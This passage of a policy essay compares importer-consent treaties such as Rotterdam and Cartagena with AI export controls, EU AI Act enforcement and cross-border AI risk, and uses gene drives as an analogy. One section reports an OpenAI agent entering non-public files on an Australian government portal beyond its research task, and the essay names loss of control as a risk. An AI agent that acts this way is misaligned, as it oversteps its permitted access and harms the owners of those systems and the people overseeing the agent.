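Toruna could avoid reviewing every release by publishing decisions for classes of model, as Rotterdam parties do for listed chemicals. It might accept most models, set conditions for those that can find serious security flaws, and refuse those that give substantial help with making biological weapons. A company could then check its model against Toruna's decisions before offering it there, and the exporting government could enforce the refusals.

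The EU has adopted a similar measure for one class of AI system. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The ban also applies to European suppliers, so it would meet an equal-treatment rule like Rotterdam's, but exporting states have no duty to enforce it. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services.

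More general classes are difficult to define. Carbosulfan has a fixed chemical structure, while a model's abilities depend on its training, the tools connected to it and the skill of its users. Computing power is relatively easy to count, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took 3.3 × 10²⁵, and scores the model 142 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released 14 months later, scores 150 with an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. A country that refused models above the threshold would have kept out the weaker of these two and admitted the stronger.

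Classifying models by test results would track their danger more closely, although testers can miss an ability or discover it only after release. Governments could share the work of testing, as they share assessments through the Rotterdam Convention's guidance documents. The European Commission already receives safety reports on the most advanced models from companies that follow its code of practice, and summaries of those reports could help countries that have no testers. But if a treaty let any party block a listing, as Rotterdam does, the countries where AI companies are based could keep those companies' models off the list.

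### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Governments already refuse AI services, but usually after people have started using them. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect when the company received it, and OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

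The authority soon set conditions for suspending its order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object, and ask users in Italy to declare their age. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI met enough of the conditions for the service to return after about a month. This was close to conditional consent, except that Italy imposed the conditions four months after ChatGPT's public release.

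The authority had more difficulty with the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked two DeepSeek companies what data they collected and whether they stored it in China, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and were not subject to EU data protection law. They had also removed their app from Italian app stores.

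Officials checked on 30 January and found the website still worked and existing users could log in. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) therefore ordered an immediate halt to processing the data of people in Italy. Millions of people around the world had downloaded the app within days of its launch, so some data from Italy had probably already gone to China.

The order did little to restrict the use of DeepSeek's weights. Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* notes that the company also publishes open models. An Italian firm could run a downloaded copy on its own computers without sending any data to DeepSeek, and an order about DeepSeek's data processing would probably not stop it. Officials based both orders on data protection, so they didn't have to decide whether the models themselves were dangerous.

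When Italy acted in these two cases, no exporting state was required to help. OpenAI blocked its own service, while DeepSeek denied serving Italy and had appointed no representative in the EU. Under a consent treaty, the United States and China would have had to stop the supply until Italy agreed to it.

Even a government's authority to act can be uncertain. In November 2024 the Garante issued a further decision against OpenAI that included a fine. According to PPC Land, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on jurisdictional grounds without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. The consent treaties reduce this uncertainty by having each party name its competent authority in advance.

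### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The rules also apply to companies based outside the EU. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows the Commission to ask a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate".

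Before making such a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the company, and if the company offers safety commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. Companies must notify the Commission of models that pose systemic risk, but don't have to wait for its agreement before selling them. This requirement is closer to an export notice under Article 12 of the Rotterdam Convention than to prior informed consent, though the EU has much stronger powers to act afterwards.

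The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that one set covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November about recent safety incidents. An open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including removal from the market. The Commission does not appear to have withdrawn a model.

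### Refusing after supply has begun

If Toruna copied the European approach, a company could supply its model without asking permission, and officials would have to find a reason to stop it. If they did not respond, the supply would continue, whereas under Cartagena seed stays out unless officials agree to let it in. By the time they acted, schools and businesses might depend on the service, which would make withdrawing it more costly and unpopular.

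Acting later could also let a small office concentrate on the few models that caused trouble, with evidence of how people used them. This seems reasonable for API access, where the company can end the service. It is a poor substitute for prior consent when the company hands over the weights, because the company couldn't withdraw every copy even if ordered to.

Toruna would also have less influence than Italy or the EU. OpenAI had good reason to satisfy a regulator in a large European market, but might leave a small one. A foreign company with no staff or assets in Toruna could ignore a fine. A duty on the exporting state would help most in these cases, although an exporting government could also use export licences to restrict AI for its own reasons.

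### Trade rules on digital services

Trade law could limit these refusals too. API access is probably a service, which would bring it under the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). A WTO member has to open a service sector to foreign suppliers only if it has promised to, so Toruna would need to check what it had promised on computer services. If it had promised full access, blocking all foreign models could count as a quota of zero.

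The WTO's Appellate Body applied that reasoning to American bans on internet gambling in 2005, in a case brought by Antigua and Barbuda. It accepted that the bans could be necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. Toruna could rely on similar exceptions for public order, health or privacy, but would struggle to defend refusing a foreign model if a local company offered one with the same abilities.

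GATS doesn't have a rule like the SPS Agreement's requirement to base health measures on a risk assessment, so Toruna might find it easier to refuse a model than modified maize. It would still need evidence that the refusal was necessary.

Some newer trade agreements go further to protect digital trade. *Trading Intelligence*, a report on AI and trade, describes cross-border data flows as essential to AI and discusses how to prevent new barriers. The USMCA, the agreement under which Mexico lost its maize case, bars governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of import or sale. Regulators may still demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection, but routine disclosure before every import might not fit that exception. It is unclear whether model weights count as source code, but officials could often avoid the question by testing the model through an API instead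 of asking for a copy.

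## Exporter licensing of AI compared with importer consent

An importing state can refuse a transfer only if someone is willing to make it. The exporting state first decides whether the most advanced AI chips, and at times the models themselves, can be sent, by granting or refusing an export licence.

An export licence is the exporting state's permission to send an item abroad, given for that state's own reasons. Suppose a bank in Toruna, the invented farming country, orders American AI chips that need one. The seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. Officials consider who would receive the chips, whether the buyer might pass them on, and how they could harm the United States. If the officials refuse, the seller can't ship the chips, even if Toruna's government badly wants the order to go ahead.

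The 2018 US law behind these licences aims to stop exports that would strengthen another country's military in ways that harm American security, and to keep the United States ahead in technology. Refusing a licence may also protect people in Toruna, for instance if the buyer would have passed the chips to criminals. But the law doesn't aim to ensure that the bank's new software treats Toruna's borrowers fairly. By contrast, an exporting state that blocks a pesticide under the Rotterdam Convention may be enforcing the importing state's own decision.

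### The Framework for AI Diffusion

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to license AI exports worldwide through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most powerful closed models, to any country, but relaxed this requirement much more for some countries than for others.

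| Destination | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 favoured places, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Usually no licence, if the buyer certified that it would follow the rules | Usually no licence, if the recipient had strong security |
| Most other countries | Small orders without a licence, larger ones up to a national limit | Normally refused, except for companies based in the United States or a favoured place |
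| China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Normally refused | Normally refused |

Toruna would have been in the middle group. Its national limit for 2025 to 2027 would have been 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed. That equals about 165,000 chips rated at 4,800 units each, which was the rule's main threshold for an advanced chip. The limit would have allowed far fewer of the fastest chips. Once licences for Toruna reached the limit, the bureau would have refused any more.

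A data centre company could get a larger allowance by passing an American security review. By 2027 it could have held 5,064 million units in each country, more than six times Toruna's national limit. The bureau set these allowances about a year behind what it expected the most advanced models to need, so companies in the middle group could have built useful models but probably not the leading ones.

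The control on weights applied to closed models (those whose weights aren't published) trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The bureau expected models of this size to make attacks that threaten American security much easier to carry out. It was especially cautious about weights because a terrorist group that obtained one copy could keep the model's full abilities permanently. The rule also covered foreign models trained on chips made with American technology, so a Brazilian developer might have needed an American licence to send its own model to Toruna.

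The framework exempted open-weight models. The bureau knew of none trained with that much computing power, and judged that the benefits of publishing weights, such as helping small research groups, outweighed the risks for the time being. The framework also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because an attacker would have no reason to steal them.

API access faced no new restrictions either. Toruna's bank could have used the most powerful American model online but not installed it. That distinction makes sense if the worry is theft of the weights, but it would do little for the bank's customers, who would be dealing with the same model either way.

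### Withdrawal and the November 2026 rule

The Trump administration dropped the framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Industry and American allies had protested against it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

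But the announcement didn't repeal the rule. After a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, another law firm, Pillsbury, warned companies that the framework was still legally in effect even though the bureau wasn't enforcing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

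The repeal ended the special control on model weights, but extensive controls on chips remain. Even before November, sellers needed licences to export chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only pre-approved companies are involved.

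The rule also covers computing power that customers use over the internet. A data centre in Toruna that holds American chips would need an American licence to start renting more than 12 million TPP of capacity to a Chinese company, even if the chips arrived years ago for another purpose. The bureau's authority to require this is disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. A treaty on importer consent would face the same difficulty with API access.

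A January 2026 rule lets China buy some advanced chips, under conditions that protect American buyers as well as American security. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough of the product and that making more for China won't use factory capacity they need (Federal Register, 2026). Shipments to China and Macau also can't exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States.

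The United States wants to sell AI technology as well as restrict it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the government to promoting American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial use. ("Super Intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) In the five newly added countries, chips going to American companies don't need a licence if the exporter meets reporting rules. Malaysian firms may therefore find it easier to rent computing power from an American company than to own the chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

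### When the developer restricts access

A developer can control exports privately by choosing who may use its model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic said wider access could lead to large-scale cyberattacks.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Germany's cybersecurity agency held talks with Anthropic but could not run its own tests, and officials from seven other European agencies did not report even that much contact. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called it deeply concerning that companies, rather than regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks. Marietje Schaake, a former member of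 the European Parliament who advised on the EU's code of practice for AI, had similar concerns about private control and called for agreed rules on disclosure and oversight.

Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and much of western Europe (Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*). The organisations included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Many of the others were companies that run banks, power grids or telephone networks, so a country's presence on the list didn't mean its government could test the model. No African or Latin American country was among those named.

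On 12 June the US Commerce Department went further than Anthropic had, ordering the company to keep all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for customers everywhere, and three days later the exact security concern was still unclear, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026). *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco and some other early testers kept the preview version, while ENISA lost access.

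By 27 June Anthropic had permission to restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026). The government then lifted the order, and Fable 5 was due to return worldwide on 1 July with stricter safety filters (Financial Express, *Is Claude Fable 5 still inaccessible in India despite US clearance?*, 2026). Customers in India and Europe had lost a service their own governments had not objected to.

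OpenAI also restricted its strongest cyber model, saying in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Britain's institute had tested that model before its release too, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

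### Who decides and who pays for mistakes

| | Importer consent | Export licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The importing state | The exporting state |
| Who is protected | People and the environment in the importing state | The exporting state's security and technological lead |
| What silence means | The importing state's silence normally blocks the transfer under Basel and Cartagena, but only for a time under Rotterdam | Where the rules require a licence, the exporter must wait for one; the importing state's silence has no effect |
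| Who bears the cost of a wrong approval | Mostly people in the importing state | The exporting state and anyone else whom the item's users harm |
| Who bears the cost of a wrong refusal | People in the importing state who wanted the item, and the seller | The same people and the seller, but they have little or no say over the decision if they live abroad |

A company's own restrictions work much like an export licence, but the company may also be protecting its reputation and can change them without any legal procedure.

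The most important difference is probably whether the people harmed by a wrong refusal can complain to the government that made it. If Toruna's government wrongly keeps out a model that finds tumours, its patients suffer, but they can complain to their own health minister. If American officials wrongly block the export, the same patients suffer and have no vote in the United States. American companies have a reason to argue for them, because they lose sales, but they will probably argue much harder for a large market than for Toruna. Exporter licensing would therefore probably be too strict more often towards small, poor countries.

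### Fear of denial and fear of supply

One objection to importer consent for AI is that most states fear being denied AI more than being sent it. If so, a right to refuse would protect them against the less urgent danger.

Events in 2026 give this some support. Daniel Privitera, founder of the Berlin AI nonprofit KIRA, warned that Europe had no plan for securing access to the most advanced AI, The Decoder reports. An Indian newspaper treated access to Mythos as an honour. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to keep the EU from depending on foreign governments for access to strategically important AI, according to Solicitors Journal. Malaysia and Indonesia, which have worked hard to keep out other countries' plastic waste, now need American permission before many of their companies can buy advanced chips.

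Governments have also tried to keep AI out. Italy acted against ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and the EU banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. But these examples come from a few places, several of them rich, so they can't show what most states fear.

A government can have both fears about the same model. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, asked whether tools as powerful as Mythos would eventually be on the open market. She said this mattered for both security and sovereignty, so she may have feared both that attackers would have such tools and that Germany would depend on foreign companies for them. Toruna could likewise want Mythos for the engineers who protect its power grid but not want every criminal in the country to have it.

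The older treaties also deal with mixed interests. India has not accepted Basel's ban on waste exports from rich countries, and its recyclers want some of the materials the ban blocks. A consent procedure lets a government admit useful imports and refuse harmful ones, so wanting AI is not a reason to reject a veto. But a veto doesn't oblige anyone to supply Toruna. If its main problem is that Anthropic or the US government won't let it use a model, it needs a promise of access, and none of the three consent treaties offers a template for that.

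### Requiring both states to approve

A treaty could require approval from both the exporting and the importing state. Suppose Toruna's bank wants to install the weights of a powerful American model. American officials would check whether the bank could protect the weights from theft, and Toruna's officials would check how the model treated local customers. Each government would assess the risk it has more reason to care about.

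Waste law already comes close to this, because the Basel Convention requires exporting states to block a shipment if they have reason to believe the importer will mismanage it, even if the importing state has consented. The Diffusion Framework also gave both governments a role, because the bureau could double Toruna's limit if Toruna's government promised to protect the chips. But that promise concerned American security, and making it would have let Toruna import more chips without giving it any new power to refuse them.

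If an item already needs an American licence, requiring Toruna's approval as well would not make Toruna easier to exclude, because Toruna would hold the extra veto, but the bank would have to wait for two offices instead of one. The risk of exclusion would be greater if the treaty made every exporting state require a licence, because Toruna could then lose access to models it can now buy freely. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring the exporting state to give reasons for refusing a licence and to allow API access whenever its only concern is the theft of weights.

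Toruna would also have to be free to refuse. The November rule says the United States may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new limits on chips. The United States could put similar pressure on a government reluctant to admit an American model. Toruna might then accept the model because it needed the chips, much as Guinea-Bissau considered foreign waste because it needed the money.

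Requiring approval from both governments seems most worthwhile for closed weights that a customer wants to install, and for versions of cyber models without the usual safeguards. Applying the rule to every chatbot would burden small offices for little benefit. It would also do nothing about a model whose weights anyone can download. US export controls on strong encryption failed in the 1990s largely because people could get it freely elsewhere. Solicitors Journal points out that AI companies have more control, because they run their best models on their own computers and few outsiders have the hardware to run a stolen copy. But open-weight models keep improving. If they stay as close behind the best closed models as they have been in 2026, refusing a closed model may often keep its abilities out of the importing country for only a few months.

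## AI risks borne by states outside the transaction

Even if the governments of the United States and Toruna, the invented farming country, both approve the sale of a powerful model to a bank in Toruna, people in other countries may bear part of the risk. Criminals could steal the model from the bank and use it to attack hospitals in Chile. Chile would then be a third state harmed by a transfer that its government was never asked to approve.

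The argument that importer consent can't deal with this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Consent justifies a risk only to those who give it.
2. Some harms from AI can fall on any country. Examples are cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators can't stop.
3. An agreement between the exporting and importing states therefore doesn't justify the risk of those harms to other states.

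This could be called the mismatch argument, because the states that decide are not the only ones that bear the risk.

### Why Toruna would consent

Suppose Toruna is one of 100 states. Deploying an AI model there would bring Toruna a benefit worth 5 but create a total expected loss of 100, such as a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000. If the loss is spread evenly, each state can expect to lose 1. Toruna has an expected net gain of 4, so it consents. The other 99 states have a combined expected loss of 99, which leaves all 100 states together with an expected net loss of 95.

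The exporting state is one of the 99, but it might also approve if its company made a profit of more than 1. Even with a profit of 10, the 100 states together would be 85 worse off.

Toruna's officials could have a good reason to agree even if they had an excellent risk assessment and were neither poor nor corrupt, so training them or giving them more information wouldn't solve the problem.

The result depends on how widely the loss is spread. If more than 5 of the 100 fell on Toruna, its government would refuse out of self-interest, which would also protect everyone else. Importer consent can therefore protect third states by accident if the importing state bears enough of the harm.

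### Risks that nobody consented to

The first premise is hard to reject, but it doesn't show that Chile's consent is necessary. Countries impose small risks on one another all the time. A country doesn't need other governments' permission to keep poultry in crowded sheds, even though this slightly raises the chance of a flu pandemic. The refinery near the border needed only consultation with the neighbour. A risk may be acceptable without consent if it is small, if the state creating it takes reasonable care, or if every country creates similar risks and shares in the benefits.

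The deployment in Toruna could still be justified to Chile, but somebody would have to give a reason other than Toruna's agreement.

Shared benefits may not justify the risks to other countries if a few countries receive most of the benefits. Governments have a similar worry about synthetic biology, which uses genetic engineering to design or change living things. A few rich countries and companies hold most of the advanced research and patents, according to Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026). Poorer countries could therefore face the risks without sharing the benefits.

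### Most everyday harms stay local

One objection to the second premise is that most everyday AI harms stay in the country that uses the system. If cancer-detection software misses tumours in Toruna's hospitals, or a bank's model unfairly refuses loans to Toruna's farmers, people in Chile are no worse off. Toruna's government should decide about those risks, and giving Chile a vote would be intrusive.

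The mismatch argument doesn't depend on the three kinds of cross-border harm being equally likely, and a rare harm can still make up most of the expected loss. Cyberattacks already cross borders routinely. A pathogen released in Toruna could spread through its airports, though a model would add to that danger only if it gave real help to someone who couldn't otherwise have made the pathogen. Loss of control over an AI system is the most disputed of the three.

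Leaving local harms to the importing state and dealing with harms to other states internationally should work for software that only reads medical scans. It is harder with a general-purpose model, because a clinic can use the same model as a criminal who targets people abroad.

A better objection is that Toruna's decision may make little difference. If customers in 99 other countries can already use the model, an attacker can probably get access through one of them, and one more importer adds very little to Chile's risk. This is a good reason not to blame Toruna, but it doesn't help the case for importer consent, because Toruna's refusal would then protect neither Chile nor Toruna.

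### The Australian incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and OpenAI was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

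Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The known harm was therefore limited, but Australia had no chance to refuse it, because nobody was exporting the agent to Australia or any other country. Even if Australia had banned every OpenAI product, the agent could still have reached the portal.

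A duty to notify would have been more useful than a veto. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The notice was emailed to an address for tips from the public, and staff first noticed it the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

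Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also look into why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Gene drives and the Cartagena Protocol

The older consent treaties also leave out states that a hazard may reach later. Basel lets transit states refuse a shipment but gives no such right to a state downstream of the disposal site. Under the Cartagena Protocol, the problem is clearest with gene drives, which can spread into states that were never asked for consent.

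A gene normally passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive passes it to nearly all of them, as News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* explains, so a change made in a few mosquitoes can spread through a wild population. Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium led by Imperial College London, has used gene drives to wipe out caged populations of a malaria-carrying mosquito. It hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030, according to UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*. Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild.

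Suppose Ghana approved a release of gene-drive mosquitoes bred in its own laboratories. Moloo writes in *Cutting Corners on Consent* that high winds can carry mosquitoes hundreds of miles. Some could therefore reach Togo or Burkina Faso. The protocol's advance informed agreement procedure covers only intentional movements across a border. Ghana could say that it meant to release the mosquitoes only at home, but Togo could reply that a state that releases an organism made to spread must intend it to cross the border.

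*Regulatory and policy considerations for the implementation of gene drive-modified mosquitoes* discusses whether each country the insects might reach would have to approve them. When live insects are released to control farm pests, usually only the country of release decides. It is encouraged to inform its neighbours, who may welcome the insects if they have the same pest. The campaign group Third World Network argues that gene drives are different because they will almost inevitably cross borders and nobody can recall them.

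If the crossing counts as unintentional, two other articles apply. Article 16(3) requires Ghana to take appropriate measures to prevent it, which would be difficult with an organism made to spread. Article 17 requires Ghana to notify states that may be affected as soon as it knows of a release that could cross the border and is likely to do significant harm to biodiversity there. Ghana must also consult them immediately so they can decide how to respond. They have no veto. Article 17 also covers movements to states outside the protocol.

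Ghana would judge for itself whether significant harm was likely. If its scientists thought the mosquitoes would do nothing except reduce malaria, it might conclude that Article 17 did not require it to notify anyone. One party used similar reasoning about modified petunias and aquarium fish that had been sold unintentionally. In all, seven parties reported releases that had crossed or might have crossed a border, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Three said they had always notified the states concerned, one had done so in some cases, and three had reported the releases to neither those states nor the protocol's database.

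### The suspension in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria's work in Burkina Faso shows how much easier it is to stop a project before a gene drive is involved. In July 2025 two national agencies approved a small release of mosquitoes without a gene drive, modified to produce mostly male offspring, which don't transmit malaria. The team released the mosquitoes on 11 August, and a week later the authorities told it to suspend its work. On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project, according to Target Malaria (2025).

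APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025) reports that officials sealed the buildings that held the mosquitoes and said they would destroy the remaining samples. The government cited biosafety, limited results and scientific sovereignty. Semafor also points to anti-Western feeling under the military government. Target Malaria (2025) said in a statement on 28 August that it respected the ministry's decision.

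Burkina Faso could reverse its decision because it controlled the laboratory and the released insects carried nothing that would keep spreading through the population. If they had carried a working gene drive, sealing the laboratory would not have removed the drive from the wild, and mosquitoes might already have carried it into Mali or Ghana. Those countries would have depended on Burkina Faso's original decision, with no right to stop the release.

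Refusal can affect neighbours too. Burkina Faso had an estimated 8.1 million malaria cases and more than 16,000 deaths in 2023. The 2025 mosquitoes were only a research step and would not have reduced malaria there much. But if a later version worked, a country that refused it could deprive its neighbours, as well as its own people, of some protection.

### Consent from every affected state

A treaty could require all the affected states to agree. This would stop the deployment in Toruna, because 99 states would lose from it. But one state could also block a deployment that helped all the others. If a medical model brought a benefit of 2 to each of 99 states and an expected loss of 3 to the last one, that state's refusal would deprive the others of a total benefit of 198.

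The 99 states could offer the last state compensation. A payment of 4 would leave that state better off and still leave the others with 194. But it might hold out for 50, and other states with a veto might start making their own demands.

Limiting the veto to states that face a serious risk would help. Scientists could draw up a fairly short list of such states for a mosquito release, based on the insects' range and the winds. For a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks, the list would include nearly every country with computers. Universal consent therefore seems more practical for gene drives than for AI.

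### A majority decision

If the 100 states voted, they would reject the deployment in Toruna by 99 to 1 and approve the medical model by the same margin. But a vote doesn't measure how much each state would gain or lose. If 51 states each gained 1 and 49 each lost 10, the majority would approve a deployment that left the world 439 worse off.

Requiring a three-quarters majority would prevent that result but not every similar one. The rule also wouldn't satisfy someone who accepts the first premise, because an outvoted Chile has not agreed to the risk. One could answer that Chile accepted the voting rule when it joined the treaty. That answer is reasonable if Chile wins some votes and loses others, but not if the same small states lose every time.

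States that don't join would not be bound, and a vote on each model would take too long. Majority voting would probably work better for setting general rules than for approving individual deployments.

### Minimum standards that no importer can waive

Governments could agree on safeguards that apply even if the importing state would accept less. The Basel Convention's Ban Amendment already overrides an importing state's consent. For AI, the safeguards might include security for model weights, testing for dangerous abilities, and limits on what agents may do without human approval.

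Suppose a safeguard would cost Toruna 1 and cut the total expected loss from 100 to 2. Toruna's own expected loss would fall from 1 to 0.02. That saving of 0.98 is less than the safeguard costs, so Toruna would not buy it voluntarily, even though all the states together would save 98. If a treaty made the safeguard compulsory, Toruna would still gain 3.98 from the deployment, and the world would be 2 better off instead of 95 worse off.

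Governments find it hard to agree on standards strict enough to matter. In 2016 and 2018, countries rejected proposals to ban gene-drive releases, according to *Assessing CRISPR/Cas9 potential in SDG3 attainment*. More than 100 researchers, Britain's Royal Society and the African Union had warned that restrictive wording would hold back valuable research. The 2018 decision urged caution and asked states to assess the risks. Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) explains that it also asked them, "where appropriate", to obtain the consent, approval or involvement of communities that might be affected. The guidance on gene drives in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024) is voluntary, so a government can approve a release without following it.

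AI standards might end up just as weak, but they could be useful without every country's agreement. If the few states that host the most advanced developers enforced them, the standards would cover most of the models that worry other governments. They could also apply to a company's internal use, including agents like the one that reached the Australian portal. But those states would have a reason to be lenient with their own companies, so other governments would need access to the test results.

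Some people will object that standards take decisions away from countries that have had too little say. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants countries to assess gene drives independently and keep the final decision, UA.News reports. A minimum standard would partly allow this. Nigeria could refuse a release that met the standard, but it could not accept one that fell below it and might spread to Niger or Cameroon.

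### Liability

Liability would make whoever caused the harm pay for it. If the company supplying Toruna had to compensate the other 99 states, it could expect to pay 99. Toruna's benefit is 5, so the state would not pay enough to cover that, and the sale would not happen. No state would need a veto, and companies could still sell models that were unlikely to hurt anyone.

This works only if the company can pay. Suppose the expected loss of 100 comes from a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000, and the company's assets are worth 200. It can't lose more than 200, so its expected bill is only 2 and the sale may still go ahead. A treaty could require insurance for the full amount before deployment. If no insurer would offer it at a price the company could afford, that would be evidence that the deployment was too risky, though insurers might also refuse because they had too little data.

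Compensation also cannot reverse some harms. One person interviewed about gene-drive mosquitoes for *Ugandan stakeholder hopes and concerns about gene drive mosquitoes for malaria control* said, "There is no way you can take that back." The same is true of a released pathogen, or of model weights that thousands of people have copied.

A harmed state must also discover what happened and who was responsible. Australia found out because OpenAI searched its own records and reported the breach. A company facing a large claim might search less carefully, so penalties for hiding an incident would have to be much higher than those for reporting one.

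Governments have been slow to accept liability for modified organisms. Under the Cartagena Protocol, the parties were to try to agree on liability rules within four years of their first meeting. They adopted a supplementary protocol on liability in 2010, and it took effect in 2018. *Regulation of GM Organisms for Invasive Species Control* reported 42 parties to the supplementary protocol, about a quarter of the Cartagena Protocol's membership.

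Liability seems best suited to harms like the Australian breach, where the government could claim the cost of the investigation and repairs. For a pathogen that could kill people in many countries, compulsory safeguards before deployment would protect people far better than a right to sue afterwards.
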